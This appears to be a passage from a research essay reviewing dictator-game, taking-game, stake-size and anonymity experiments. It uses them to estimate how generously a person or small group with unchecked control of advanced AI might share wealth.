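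Robbers may also find it easier to take from a crowd because each victim loses so little. Taking a euro from each of eight billion people would bring in €8 billion, and most of them would hardly miss it. Spreading the loss matters only if people judge a theft by what each victim loses rather than by the total. If they do, a controller of advanced AI could become enormously rich without doing anything that felt very wrong. The Cologne experiment reveals little about which way people judge, because it always had 16 victims and never let anyone take more than half. A later experiment at least removed the limit on taking.

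### A higher limit, finance professionals and pairs

Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024), in *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, first repeated the original game with students at the University of Innsbruck. Everybody started with €6.25 from the experimenters rather than money earned in other games. The Cologne result was evidently not a fluke, since 81 of the 119 robbers (68%) took half, 25 took a third, 13 took a tenth, and nobody declined.

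In the main experiment, the robbers were 222 students and 186 finance professionals from several EU countries, who could take anything from nothing to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. (The paper gives the total recruited, including victims, as 878 in one place and 874 in another, but the results use these two groups.) Students could gain up to €100 and professionals up to €300, because the experimenters converted points into money at a higher rate for professionals.

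Students deciding alone could take everything, and took 69.0% of the victims' money on average. In the replication, where the limit was 50%, robbers took 42% on average, and 68% of them took the maximum. The higher limit therefore went with a much larger average loss for each victim, about €4.30 out of €6.25 rather than about €2.60. Few robbers can have thought that half was the most anyone could decently take.

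The Innsbruck students also took a larger share than List's students took from a single recipient. This fits the idea that people treat groups worse than individuals, but the Innsbruck students also had about 20 times as much to gain, could not choose to give, and were not already richer than their victims.

Finance professionals deciding alone took 64.1%, somewhat less than the students. But the professionals were also older, averaging 40 compared with 23, and 83% of them were men, while most of the students were women. Bachler and colleagues ran 960 versions of their analysis with different combinations of controls, and only 14 showed a significant difference between the groups.

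One of those controls was a separate test of how people divide money, which classed 45% of the students and 31% of the professionals as selfish. Adjusting for selfishness can hide part of the difference between bankers and students. But even the unadjusted figures don't support the view that finance attracts unusually greedy people. The victims, all students, wrongly expected the professionals to take more than students would.

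Bachler and colleagues also tested the four-eyes principle, a common rule in finance that two people must approve a decision. Every robber decided once alone and once with a partner, and partners had to agree on a figure by text chat. Pairs of students took 68.7% and pairs of professionals took 66.6%, almost the same as individuals did. None of the 960 analyses found a significant effect of deciding in pairs.

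Earlier experiments with groups of dictators are no more encouraging. Bachler and colleagues cite three in which groups gave less than individuals and one, by Cason and Mui in 1997, in which groups gave more. Cason and Mui's groups talked face to face, while groups in at least two of the other experiments used text chat, which may explain the difference.

These results matter because a small group, rather than one person, might control advanced AI. In Innsbruck, both partners had the same chance of pocketing the money, and neither had to answer to anyone. A few insiders who seized power together and shared the proceeds would be in a similar position, and the experiment suggests that they would not restrain each other. It is much less informative about the four-eyes principle as banks use it, where the second person may have a duty to object and may lose their job for staying silent.

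### Free money, small losses and long odds

The victims in Innsbruck had done nothing to earn their €6.25, and those in Cologne had earned theirs by playing short games, not by working. List's students took much less from recipients who had worked for their pay. Robbers might also have spared the wages of 16 people who had worked all day, but nobody has run that experiment.

The losses were also small. Half of a victim's earnings in Cologne came to less than €6. Robbers might take less if their victims stood to lose a home or a pension, so the experiments may overstate how much people would take when the harm is serious. The 50% limit in Cologne had the opposite effect, because robbers couldn't take more even if they wanted to. Ritschel explains that the researchers wanted to protect the laboratory's reputation by not sending half of the participants home empty-handed, and that some robbers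 told them they would have liked to take more.

The odds are harder to interpret. Each robber's choice had only a one in 16 chance of counting, so taking the maximum in Cologne was worth about €6 on average. Being decent should therefore have cost little, as it did for the students who faced similar odds in Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's experiment, yet only seven of the 320 robbers declined to take anything. But the same odds also made a greedy choice less likely to hurt anyone.

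Some robbers may also have told themselves that another robber would take the money anyway. This is a bad excuse, because a robber's choice took effect only if the computer picked it, and then nobody else's choice mattered. People do not always reason so carefully, but Ritschel points to other research in which they chose in much the same way whether their decision was certain to count or only might count. Those who took half expected robbers to take 41% on average, while the seven who took nothing expected 17%. Those who took half may have done so because they expected others to take more, or they may have assumed that others were like them.

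Finally, three of the four options in Cologne involved taking money, and none involved giving any. If people use the options to work out what is normal, as List thinks, then taking 10% may have seemed restrained and taking nothing may have seemed like refusing to take part. That so few people declined is therefore weak evidence that almost everyone would rob a crowd if they had to think of it themselves. The larger number who took the maximum is harder to explain this way, because they could have taken a third or a tenth and still done what seemed to be expected of them.

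## What larger sums do to the share given

Many experiments have changed only the stakes, while the Big Robber game also increased the number of victims. Most participants who played the dictator in dictator games have had about $10 to divide, but a controller of advanced AI might have most of a country's wealth.

People can give a smaller share of a larger sum and still give more money. A dictator who gives $3 out of $10 and $200 out of $1,000 has cut the share from 30% to 20%, but the second recipient gets far more. When the stakes rise tenfold, the amount given falls only if the share falls to less than a tenth of what it was.

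Models of giving make different predictions about how larger sums affect the share given. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, multiplying every sum by 100 should leave the share unchanged. If selfishness carries a fixed moral penalty, giving should fall sharply. Suppose a dictator is choosing between keeping everything and splitting evenly, and keeping everything always feels as bad as losing $6. With $10, keeping it all is worth $4 and an even split $5, so the dictator splits. With $100, keeping it all is worth $94 and an even split only $50, so the same dictator gives nothing. Levitt and List let the moral penalty grow with the stakes, which allows any result between these two predictions.

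### Thirty-one comparisons

Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, pooled 31 comparisons between smaller and larger stakes from 21 papers with 3,233 participants. They left out experiments with imaginary money and those in which people had earned the endowment. They expressed the drop in the share given as a number of standard deviations, a unit based on how much gifts vary from person to person.

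| | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 18 | 13 |
| Average fall in the share, in standard deviations | 0.145 | 0.017 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.022 to 0.269 | −0.101 to 0.135 |
| Median size of the larger stake | $20 | $100 |
| Median ratio of larger to smaller stake | 4.5 | 10 |

Dictators therefore give a slightly smaller share when there is more to divide. If gifts have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, a plausible but rough figure, the share falls by less than four points. Single experiments had often missed an effect this small. One by Carpenter, Verhoogen and Burks had only 40 dictators and found no significant difference between $10 and $100, although its estimated effect (0.33) was more than twice the average.

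In the ultimatum game, the share hardly changed. Larney and colleagues suggest that proposers with a lot to lose don't want to risk a refusal. If so, the right to refuse is worth more to recipients as the stakes rise, and people who lost that right to an unchecked controller would lose more than the $1.20 in $10 estimated from small games. But the difference between the two games was not statistically significant, so this is only a possibility.

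The dictator result mostly describes small sums, since the larger stake was typically just $20. To see whether bigger increases have bigger effects, Larney and colleagues fitted a line to the 18 comparisons:

fall in the share (in standard deviations) = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(larger stake ÷ smaller stake)

On this line, a hundredfold increase in stakes lowers the share by 0.44 standard deviations, or about 11 points on the same assumption. The stakes would have to rise about 3,000-fold for the effect to reach 0.8 standard deviations, the conventional threshold for a large effect. The slope is uncertain, and it is statistically significant only if one rules out in advance that larger differences in stakes could have smaller effects.

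The upper end of that line also depends on a single study in Bangladesh, by Leibbrandt, Maitra and Neelim, which raised the stakes from 100 taka to 10,000, or about 100 days' pay. When dictators gave from their own money, the share fell by 1.10 standard deviations, the largest effect in the collection. When they took from money assigned to the recipient, the share left to the recipient did not fall (the estimate was −0.10). Each version had only 45 participants. In a study by Kettner and Waichman, which raised the stakes from $5 to $20, the share also fell more for giving (0.39) than for taking (0.14).

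List's data don't show whether people's moral reluctance to take money is fixed or grows with the sum. If it were fixed, the dictators in Bangladesh should have taken a larger share when the prize was 100 times larger. They didn't, which is weak evidence that the reluctance grows, as the sample was only 45 people.

### Lottery prizes of up to 1,000 euros

In a larger experiment with higher stakes, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, told students at a university in Andalusia, Spain, that they might win a lottery prize of €5, €100 or €1,000. Before learning whether they had won, the students had to commit a percentage of the prize to a charity, from nothing to all of it.

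| Prize | Students | Average share given | Average amount given | Gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | 177 | 48% | €2.40 | 21% |
| €100 | 168 | 26% | €26.19 | 35% |
| €1,000 | 171 | 22% | €219.88 | 18% |

As the prize grew 200-fold, from €5 to €1,000, the average gift grew about 92-fold, so the share given fell by more than half. Most of that fall came between €5 and €100. From €100 to €1,000, the average gift rose by €194, or 22% of the extra €900. The difference in share between those two prizes was significant only after adjusting for age and gender.

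People who gave away everything account for most of the decline. They made up roughly a third of the €5 group but only 2% of the €1,000 group. Without them, the average share would have been about 24% at €5 and 20% at €1,000. About one student in ten gave exactly half, whatever the prize. Giving away all of a €5 prize is a small sacrifice, so it is probably weak evidence of how someone would treat €1,000.

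These results don't fit the idea that keeping everything feels equally bad whatever the sum. If it felt only as bad as losing a few euros, hardly anyone would have pledged €220 to avoid the feeling, and many more students would have given nothing at €1,000 than at €5. Nearly the same proportion gave nothing at both sums, though the proportion was higher at €100, which Brañas-Garza and colleagues cannot explain. The share given falls as the sum grows, which doesn't fit Fehr and Schmidt's model either.

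The lottery may have made the students look more generous than they were. They did not know their chances of winning, and a pledge of €220 is easy to make if you don't expect to win. In a separate group that was certain to receive €5, gifts were about 11% lower. The recipients were also charities, which usually get more than anonymous strangers. The €100 group took part online during the first week of Spain's Covid lockdown, while the other two took part in classrooms, so the middle row of the table is the least comparable.

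### Ten thousand dollars, imagined and real

Researchers can test much larger sums when the money is hypothetical. In *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, Novakova and Flegr (2013) asked 524 biology students in Prague how they would divide amounts from 20 to 200,000 Czech crowns (about $1 to $10,000).

| Imaginary stakes | Share given as dictator | Share offered in the ultimatum game | Smallest share accepted |
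|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 28.3% | 45.8% | 41.9% |
| $10 | 27.9% | 43.4% | 37.9% |
| $100 | 24.7% | 40.0% | 34.7% |
| $1,000 | 23.6% | 38.7% | 33.4% |
| $10,000 | 23.3% | 37.2% | 30.1% |

The share that dictators gave fell by only five percentage points as the sum rose 10,000-fold, and by 0.3 points in the last step. The stakes explained only about 1% of the variation between answers. Ultimatum offers fell by more than dictators' gifts, the opposite of what Larney and colleagues found. One reason may be that the students also said they would accept a smaller share of a larger sum, which makes a low offer safer.

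The students in Prague were giving away imaginary money, which cost them nothing, so they may have described how they would like to behave. Forsythe and colleagues had already found that dictators behave differently when the money isn't real. Still, the levelling off at the largest sums resembles the Spanish result, which involved real money.

In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (2023), Dwyer and colleagues followed 200 people in seven countries who had each received $10,000 in real money, funded by two wealthy donors. On average, the recipients spent over $6,400 on purchases that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity.

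The larger figure needs some care because "benefiting others" was defined broadly. In TED's *How much happiness can 2 million USD buy?* (2024), Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist who worked on the study, explains that it could mean anything from a charitable donation to taking friends out for dinner. Big Think, a science website, adds that shared holidays counted too, so someone who paid for a family trip was generous by this definition even if they also enjoyed it.

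Subtracting the charitable donations leaves about $4,700 that benefited other people, largely friends and family. In a second analysis of the same purchases, Stenlund, Guo and colleagues' *How spending decisions shape happiness in everyday life* counts 1,067 gifts to individuals, averaging $529, or about $2,800 per participant. Some of those gifts went to strangers, such as cash for a homeless person. Friends and family probably received between $2,800 and $4,700, depending on how much shared spending is counted. Gopnik (2023), in *The Instinct to Share Our Good Fortune*, puts the share that went to strangers at around 20%.

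The donations are more relevant to an unchecked controller, who would have no personal ties to most of the people affected. They came to about 17% of the $10,000. Of the 200 participants, 129 gave to an organisation at least once, which is about the same as the proportion of dictators in Engel's data who give something.

The participants were not typical of their countries. TED, the organisation known for its talks, recruited them mainly through Twitter. Its call for volunteers described a mysterious experiment and did not mention money. Stenlund and colleagues report that participants needed an active Twitter account and some fluency in English, that 85% had a university degree, and that they leaned somewhat to the left. People who follow TED and volunteer for an unexplained experiment may well be more generous than average.

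The rules also encouraged giving, because participants had to spend all the money within three months and could not save or invest it. A person who would normally have put $5,000 in the bank had to find another use for it, and giving some away was an easy one. The money was also a gift from strangers, and Dunn thinks their generosity may have inspired participants to be generous too.

To test whether people gave to improve their reputations, the researchers told half the participants to share their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private, though the private group still had to report every purchase to the researchers. Spending on others was similar in both groups, although the researchers had predicted that the public group would be more generous. Donations to charity differed more, at 23% of spending in the public group and 15% in the private one, according to Big Think.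 That gap just missed statistical significance, so an audience may have increased donations even though it did not noticeably change total spending on others.

The study shows that some people give away substantial sums of real money. The $10,000 windfall was more than four months' income for the median participant, who earned $26,900 a year. Nobody received a smaller windfall to divide, so the study cannot show whether the share given falls as the stakes rise.

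### Extending the curve to a billion euros

It is tempting to draw a line through results like these and read off what someone would do with a fortune. The three averages from the Spanish lottery show why that doesn't work. A straight line in the logarithm of the prize assumes that the share loses the same number of percentage points with every tenfold increase. The best-fitting line is:

share = 54.0 − 11.6 × log₁₀(prize in euros)

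A power law assumes instead that the share loses the same proportion of itself each time. The best fit, calculated on the logarithms of both quantities, is:

share = 58.2 × (prize in euros)^−0.15

With each tenfold increase, the share falls by 11.6 points on the straight line and by about 29% of its previous value under the power law. A third curve, in which the share levels off, passes through all three averages:

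share = 20.1 + 63 ÷ (prize in euros)^0.51

| Prize | Observed share | Straight line | Power law | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | 48% | 46% | 46% | 48% |
| €100 | 26% | 31% | 29% | 26% |
| €1,000 | 22% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| €10,000 | no data | 8% | 15% | 21% |
| €1 billion | no data | −50% | 2.6% | 20% |

The straight line and the power law differ by less than two percentage points at every prize the students faced. At a billion euros, the straight line implies that the winner would take €500 million from the charity. Treating this negative share as zero makes the prediction possible but not much more believable, because giving would still stop at a prize of about €47,000. The power law predicts a gift of €26 million, a small share, though some people argue that a tiny share of vast wealth would be enough for everyone else. If the share levels off, the gift is about €200 million.

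The third curve fits perfectly because it has three adjustable numbers and only three averages to match, so the fit is no reason to trust it. As a rough check, Dwyer's participants donated about 17% of $10,000 and the students in Prague imagined giving 23%, both well above the 8% on the straight line. That counts against the steepest decline, but the settings are too different for these results to decide between the other two curves. Even a perfect experiment at €10,000 would test a sum 100,000 times smaller than €1 billion.

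A billion euros also differs from €1,000 in what it can buy. A student who gives up €220 may have to go without something, while a billionaire who gives up €220 million may not notice any change in daily life. That could make people more generous with a fortune, or they could come to want things only a fortune can buy, such as power over other people. None of these experiments used sums large enough for either change to appear.

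The evidence suggests that as windfalls grow from a few dollars to several months' income, people give a modestly smaller share but a much larger amount. Most people still gave something at the highest stakes, but about one in five students gave nothing out of €1,000, and about a third of Dwyer's participants gave nothing to any organisation. Forecasting what a single controller with a fortune would give would require evidence other than this trend.

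## Giving when nobody is watching, in the laboratory and outside it

The people who received $10,000 from Dwyer and colleagues had to report every purchase to the researchers, and in most dictator games the experimenter can see what each dictator gives. An unchecked controller of advanced AI would not have to report to anyone. If people give mainly so that others will think well of them, a controller would share less than dictators do in ordinary games.

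### Envelopes with blank paper

In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) suspected that dictators gave money to avoid looking greedy to the experimenter, or because they hoped to take part in future experiments. They therefore designed a double-blind procedure that kept the experimenter from finding out how much each dictator gave.

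Fifteen students sat in one room and 14 recipients in another. One of the 15 became the monitor, for an extra $10, and handed a plain envelope to each of the other 14, who were the dictators. Twelve envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips, and two held 20 blank slips and no money. Each dictator opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box at the back of the room, pocketed ten pieces of paper and sealed the other ten back in, so every envelope came back equally thick. Somebody who gave $2, for example, returned two bills and eight slips. The monitor then took the envelopes to the other room, gave one to each recipient and wrote down the amounts without any names.

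Because of the two envelopes without money, the experimenters could not tell whether any particular dictator had been selfish, even if all of them kept everything.

About two thirds of the 36 dictators gave nothing, and 84% gave either nothing or $1. Two split the money evenly, and one gave away $9. *Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2006) puts the average gift at 9.2% of the endowment, compared with 24% in Forsythe and colleagues' experiment. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that dictators share mainly because of what others might think or do, and predicted that truly anonymous gifts would be rare outside the laboratory too.

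But the procedure did more than hide dictators' choices from the experimenter. It also let a selfish dictator hope that the recipient would blame bad luck. If eight of the 12 dictators with money gave nothing in a typical session, ten recipients got only blank paper, including two whose dictators had no money to give. Dictators may also have taken the secrecy as a hint that the researchers expected them to keep the money. Some may have doubted that the recipients existed, a concern that Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Moore raised in 2001.

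EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games* summarises a further experiment from 1996, in which Hoffman, McCabe and Smith removed the protections in stages. They first dropped the monitor and the two envelopes that held no money. Next, they recorded what each dictator had returned. In the last version, dictators wrote their decision on a form and the experimenter paid them in person. Gifts rose as privacy weakened, but most differences between versions were not significant, so it is unclear which protection mattered most.

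Large gifts can become rare even without secrecy. In another version of the original experiment, the experimenter could see every decision, but the dictators had won their role in a quiz and the instructions described the division as a sale. Only 4% gave $4 and nobody gave $5. The gifts were not significantly different from those in the double-blind version. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (Buchanan, 2017) reports that when Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren combined anonymity, earned money and high stakes, dictators kept everything 97% of the time. That result may be a better starting point than Engel's averages for predicting what a controller would give if they felt entitled to the wealth and could decide in private.

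### Mixed results from later experiments

Koch and Normann repeated the double-blind procedure with students at Royal Holloway, using £1 coins and metal discs. They posted the gifts to strangers picked at random from phone directories. When the recipients also got the instructions, 58% of dictators kept everything and the average gift was 10.3%. When the money arrived without explanation, 64% kept everything and the average gift was 9.4%.

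These figures are close to the original ones. They suggest that people who still give under a double-blind procedure aren't trying to earn the recipient's good opinion, since the second group of recipients never knew that anyone had made a choice. But with only 36 dictators in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a 20-percentage-point difference in the proportion who gave.

Other researchers found that it hardly mattered whether the experimenter could identify the dictators. Bolton and colleagues found no significant effect in 1998. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You! Anonymity and Prosocial Behavior in the Laboratory*, found none in any of three common games. The Danish experiment by Cappelen and colleagues was also double-blind, yet its dictators who could give but not take gave more often than dictators in most games where the experimenter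 could identify them.

Franzen and Pointner (2012), in *Anonymity in the dictator game revisited*, got the opposite result in two experiments with 290 participants. They used randomised response, a survey technique in which chance decides whether people give their own answer or a prescribed one, so nobody can tell whether a given answer is the person's own. Gifts fell to negligible amounts, well below those under the standard double-blind procedure. Franzen and Pointner conclude that people are selfish once they really believe they are anonymous. Alternatively, the element of chance may have made a selfish choice feel less like the participant's own.

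Barmettler and colleagues' comparison is probably the most trustworthy, because they changed only what the experimenter knew. Hiding choices from the experimenter may therefore have only a small effect by itself, and the very low gifts in the original experiment may have come from the combination of secrecy, excuses and hints.

*Giving in Dictator* (2012), a discussion paper from Jena, offers a kinder explanation of giving, with evidence that dictators want to compensate recipients for their vulnerable position in the game. If so, an unchecked controller would be more generous to people because they are powerless. But dictators in these experiments usually know that they got their role by luck and could just as easily have been the recipient, and somebody who had fought for control of advanced AI might not believe that about their own position.

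### Paying to leave before the recipient finds out

Some people give only because the recipient knows there is money to share. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked students at Carnegie Mellon University to split $10 with another student in the room who had not yet heard about the game. After the dictators had decided, the researchers offered them $9 to leave instead. If they accepted, the other student would get nothing and never learn of the game.

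Of the 40 dictators, 11 accepted the offer, although those who cared only about money would have done better to keep all $10, and those who cared about the recipient would have done better to keep $9 and give $1.

In a second study, the researchers repeated the experiment and added a private version in which the recipient would get any gift as an unexplained extra payment for an earlier task. Whether the dictator stayed or left, the recipient would not learn about the game.

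| | Dictators | Planned to give something | Average planned gift | Took the $9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 40 | 68% | $2.40 | 28% |
| Repeat of the first study | 21 | 76% | $2.67 | 43% |
| Recipient never learns of the game | 24 | 54% | $1.79 | 4% |

In the first two groups, 17 of the 43 people who had planned to give something changed their minds and took the $9, but only one person in the private version did. This difference rules out some more mundane explanations, such as people accepting the offer just because the researchers made it.

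Dana and colleagues suggest that people dislike falling short of what they think the recipient expects. Suppose a dictator thinks the recipient expects $5, and each dollar of disappointment feels as bad as losing 50 cents. Keeping all $10 is then worth $7.50, splitting it evenly is worth $5, and leaving quietly is worth the full $9. By this reasoning, anyone who planned to give more than $1 purely to meet expectations should have left, but 26 of the 43 givers stayed. They presumably had some other reason to give. More than half also gave something in the private version. The average gift there was about a third lower, although the difference was not statistically significant in such small groups.

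Lazear, Malmendier and Weber found a larger effect when people could avoid the game from the start. In *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences* (2012), 74% of dictators shared when they had to play, but fewer than a third did when they could opt out. Higher pay for taking part persuaded some people to stay, mostly those who shared least.

Differences in privacy may explain why these results seem to clash with the experiment at Royal Holloway, where it made no difference whether recipients knew about the game. The Carnegie Mellon students made their choices with the experimenter watching, while those at Royal Holloway had complete privacy. Perhaps that privacy had already stopped people who give for appearances from giving, so that only people with reasons of their own still gave. Other evidence is mixed. Winking (2014), in *Anonymity versus privacy in the dictator game*,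 found that revealing decisions to recipients made little difference to what people gave, but Li and Cox, in *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, found that more people betrayed a partner's trust when the experiment obscured the betrayal. These findings may differ because betraying somebody who relied on you feels worse than disappointing a stranger who did not.

A controller who would share if asked would have many ways to avoid being asked. They would decide which meetings to attend, whose petitions to read and how much to reveal about what the AI systems produced.

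### How chance can protect a reputation

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm*, turned the wish to look fair into a formal model. A dictator's satisfaction is:

U = F(1 − x, m) + t × G(x − ½)

Here x is the share given, so 1 − x is what the dictator keeps. How much the dictator really cares about fairness is t, and the dictator's social image, or how much others think the dictator cares, is m. F rises with both money and image. G is highest at an even split and falls on either side of it. Other people can't see t, so they guess it from the gift.

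Someone who gives 45% saves a little money but looks less fair than people who give half. The damage to the person's image outweighs the saving, so people give either exactly half or much less. The model therefore predicts many even splits, no gifts just below half and a range of smaller gifts. That is closer to what dictators do than Fehr and Schmidt's prediction of nothing or half. However, the model can't explain why so many give exactly nothing without a further assumption, such as that some people don't care about fairness at all.

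To test the model, Andreoni and Bernheim set a known probability that a fixed low amount would replace the dictator's decision. The recipient could not tell whether this had happened. Suppose 30 out of 100 dictators would keep everything. Without any interference, a recipient who gets nothing knows that the dictator chose it. If chance imposes a gift of nothing in half the games, 50 recipients get nothing by chance and another 15 get nothing because the dictator chose it. The probability that the dictator chose it is then only 23% (15 out of 65).

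The model predicts that as interference becomes more likely, more dictators will choose the low amount themselves and fewer will split evenly, and the participants behaved this way. Dictators who cared only about how the money was divided would have had no reason to change their choice, because it still determined the division whenever there was no interference.

A controller who let people go hungry could likewise blame a bad harvest or a technical fault, as long as nobody could check. Some dictators in the experiments go further and choose not to know how much the recipient loses by their decision, which protects them from their own judgement as well as other people's.

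### Cameras and pictures of eyes

More exposure usually makes people more generous. Andreoni and Bernheim, citing Bohnet and Frey's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games*, note that even splits are far more common when dictators and recipients face each other. Buchanan's study, *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera*, went further by filming people in a shopping mall, with their permission, and showing them on the internet. Gifts were high compared with other experiments, and a fair number of people gave away everything, but a fair number still kept everything.

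Some researchers have claimed that a mere picture of an observer can make people give more. In 2005, Haley and Fessler reported that dictators gave more when a computer displayed a stylised pair of eyes. Nettle (2013) lists several successful replications and describes the theory that people react automatically to anything that looks like a gaze.

The effect has not held up well. In *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (2017), Northover and colleagues combined the available experiments in two meta-analyses and found that pictures of eyes increased neither the amount people gave nor the chance that they would give anything. In *Do "watching eyes" influence antisocial behavior?* (2019), Dear, Dutton and Fox found that the pictures reduced harmful acts such as littering and theft by about 35%. Pictures of eyes may therefore discourage bad behaviour more than they encourage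 giving. But people who take property may fear getting caught, and an unchecked controller would not.

### Casino chips and lost wallets

Even in a double-blind experiment, people know that a researcher will study the results. To find out how people act when they don't know they are being studied, researchers have to stage situations that participants take for real life.

In *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving* (2013), Winking and Mizer ran a dictator game at bus stops in Las Vegas. A man who said he was late for a ride to the airport handed someone $20 worth of casino chips while a second man, also working for the researchers, waited nearby. In one version, the first man added that the recipient could share the chips with the second man. None of the people who believed the situation was real gave any away. When the researchers told another group that it was an experiment,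 people did share.

In the bus-stop study, the man waiting nearby had no claim to the chips and no reason to expect any, which weakens the study as evidence that laboratory generosity is an illusion. In *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter proposes a version in which both people ask for the chips and the man in a hurry hands them to whoever is closer. The second person would then have nearly as good a claim as the first. One drawback raised in the discussion is that this would add social pressure, because the second person might recognise the first one later and retaliate.

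Stoop got a very different result in the Netherlands. *From the lab to the field* (2014) compares students in a laboratory with members of the public who received an envelope of money at home, some of whom did not know that they were in an experiment. All the groups were about equally generous. Franzen and Pointner (2013) sent former participants letters containing cash that seemed meant for somebody else, and those who had given money in the laboratory were more likely to send the letters on.

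The largest study of this kind, *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), tested whether people given a lost wallet would contact its owner. Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and other public places in 40 countries. The assistants said they had found the wallet in the street, asked an employee to take care of it and left. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a shopping list, a key and business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45 in local currency.

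Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In Britain, Poland and the United States, the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15. In those countries, employees reported 46% of the wallets with no money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger one. Most people, including the economists the researchers surveyed, had expected reporting to fall as the sum rose.

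Cohn and colleagues offer two explanations. Finders care somewhat about the owner: in those three countries, they reported more wallets when there was a key inside, which is valuable only to the owner. They also dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and keeping a wallet feels more like theft when it holds more money. This supports the idea that people's moral reluctance to take money grows with the sum, for which the small experiment in Bangladesh gave only weak evidence. It doesn't show that the reluctance always grows as fast as the temptation, since nobody has tried the experiment with sums as large as a year's salary.

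The employees also had reasons to act honestly that a controller might not have. Many had a professional duty to look after lost property, and each had just accepted the wallet from someone who could have come back to ask about it. The researchers did not measure what the same employees would have done if they had been alone on an empty street and found a wallet.

The bus stop and wallet experiments differ mainly in whose money it was. Keeping the chips takes nothing from the man nearby, who had none to begin with, whereas keeping a wallet harms its owner, whose name, email address and key are inside. Even without an audience, people seem to treat keeping a windfall as a matter of preference and keeping someone's property as wrong. As in the taking games, this distinction would leave new wealth from AI systems less protected than existing property.

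### Bystanders who can punish

In real life, people who take from others risk a reaction from bystanders as well as victims. Halliday (2011), in *Rarer Actions*, added a bystander to the taking game at the University of Cape Town. Dictators started with 100 points and recipients with 20, and each point was worth one South African rand. In one version, dictators could give up to 40 points. In the other, they could also take up to 20, which was all the recipient had. A third participant had 40 points to spend on punishment, and each point spent reduced the dictator's points by three. This participant decided in advance how much to spend on each choice the dictator could make.

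When dictators could only give, 65% gave something. When they could also take, 29% gave something, nearly two thirds took something, and about a third took everything. Giving fell sharply when taking was an option, even though a punisher was present.

Third parties punished taking, but not enough to make it unprofitable. On average, they would spend 8.7 points on punishing a dictator who took everything, which cost that dictator about 26 points, and 4.3 points on punishing one who neither gave nor took, which cost about 13. The dictator who took everything therefore ended up with about 94 points, and the one who did nothing with about 87. Punishment was also poorly targeted. When taking was possible, 40% of third parties were willing to punish even a dictator who gave the maximum, compared with 11% when it wasn't.

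Since both versions had a punisher, the experiment can't show how much worse dictators would have behaved without one. The average recipient lost about a fifth of the 20 points, a far smaller share than in Maryland, where there was no punisher. But Danish recipients lost about as little without a punisher, so the punisher may not explain the difference. Halliday also cites an earlier experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, in which dictators who faced a possible punisher gave 24.5% of their endowment, no more than dictators usually give without one.

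The threat of punishment may be more effective outside the laboratory, where it can mean losing a job or going to prison, not just losing a few points. But an unchecked controller could ignore that threat, however many people were willing to punish. In Cape Town, about seven in ten third parties would pay to punish at least one choice when dictators could only give, and more than eight in ten would when dictators could also take.

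### Invincible but not invisible

People who are safe from punishment can still be influenced by what others think of them. Dana and colleagues illustrate this with Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to murder the king and take the throne. They argue that invisibility gives a person more freedom to do wrong than invincibility does, because an invincible person still knows that others are watching and may feel inhibited. Dictators in an ordinary game are safe and anonymous but not invisible, since the recipient knows that somebody chose how much to give.

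An unchecked controller would be invincible but probably also the most closely watched person in the world, so the double-blind experiments may be too pessimistic in that respect. Hoffman and colleagues interpret sharing as a kind of exchange in which people give up some of what they have for esteem, and they mention the potlatch, a ceremony where people compete by giving lavish gifts. A controller who wanted admiration might give away a great deal in public, but the money could go to whatever looked most impressive rather than to the people who needed it most.

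However, a controller could become less visible by restricting what people know. The recipients at Carnegie Mellon expected nothing when they didn't know there was $10 to share, and a population that didn't know how much the AI systems produced would be in a similar position. People who depended on the controller for everything would also have good reason to hide their disapproval.

Power does not directly protect people from seeing themselves as selfish. More than a third of the Royal Holloway students who could post coins to strangers did so, though they had nothing to gain from anyone's opinion. Koch and Normann list several possible motives, including real concern for others, the pleasure of giving, a wish to think well of oneself and the avoidance of guilt. The experiment doesn't show which of these motivated the students, but they could lead a controller to behave very differently.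 Someone who cares about the recipients will want them to have the money, whereas someone who only wants to avoid feeling selfish may be just as happy with a good excuse for keeping it.

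## Avoiding knowledge and acting through others, including AI systems

People who want to keep money without feeling selfish can avoid learning what their choice costs somebody else, or have another person make the choice. An unchecked controller of advanced AI could easily do both by leaving AI systems to work out the details of a plan and carry it out.

### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, gave dictators two options. Option A always paid the dictator $6, and option B always paid $5. The recipient's payment depended on which of two payoff tables applied:

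| | Interests conflict: dictator / recipient | Interests agree: dictator / recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| Option B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann 2013) describes the results. When dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, 74% gave up a dollar to split the money evenly. Another group knew only that the two tables were equally likely, but could click a button for free to find out which one applied. In this group, 44% did not click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among the dictators who clicked and discovered a conflict, only 25% took the $6.

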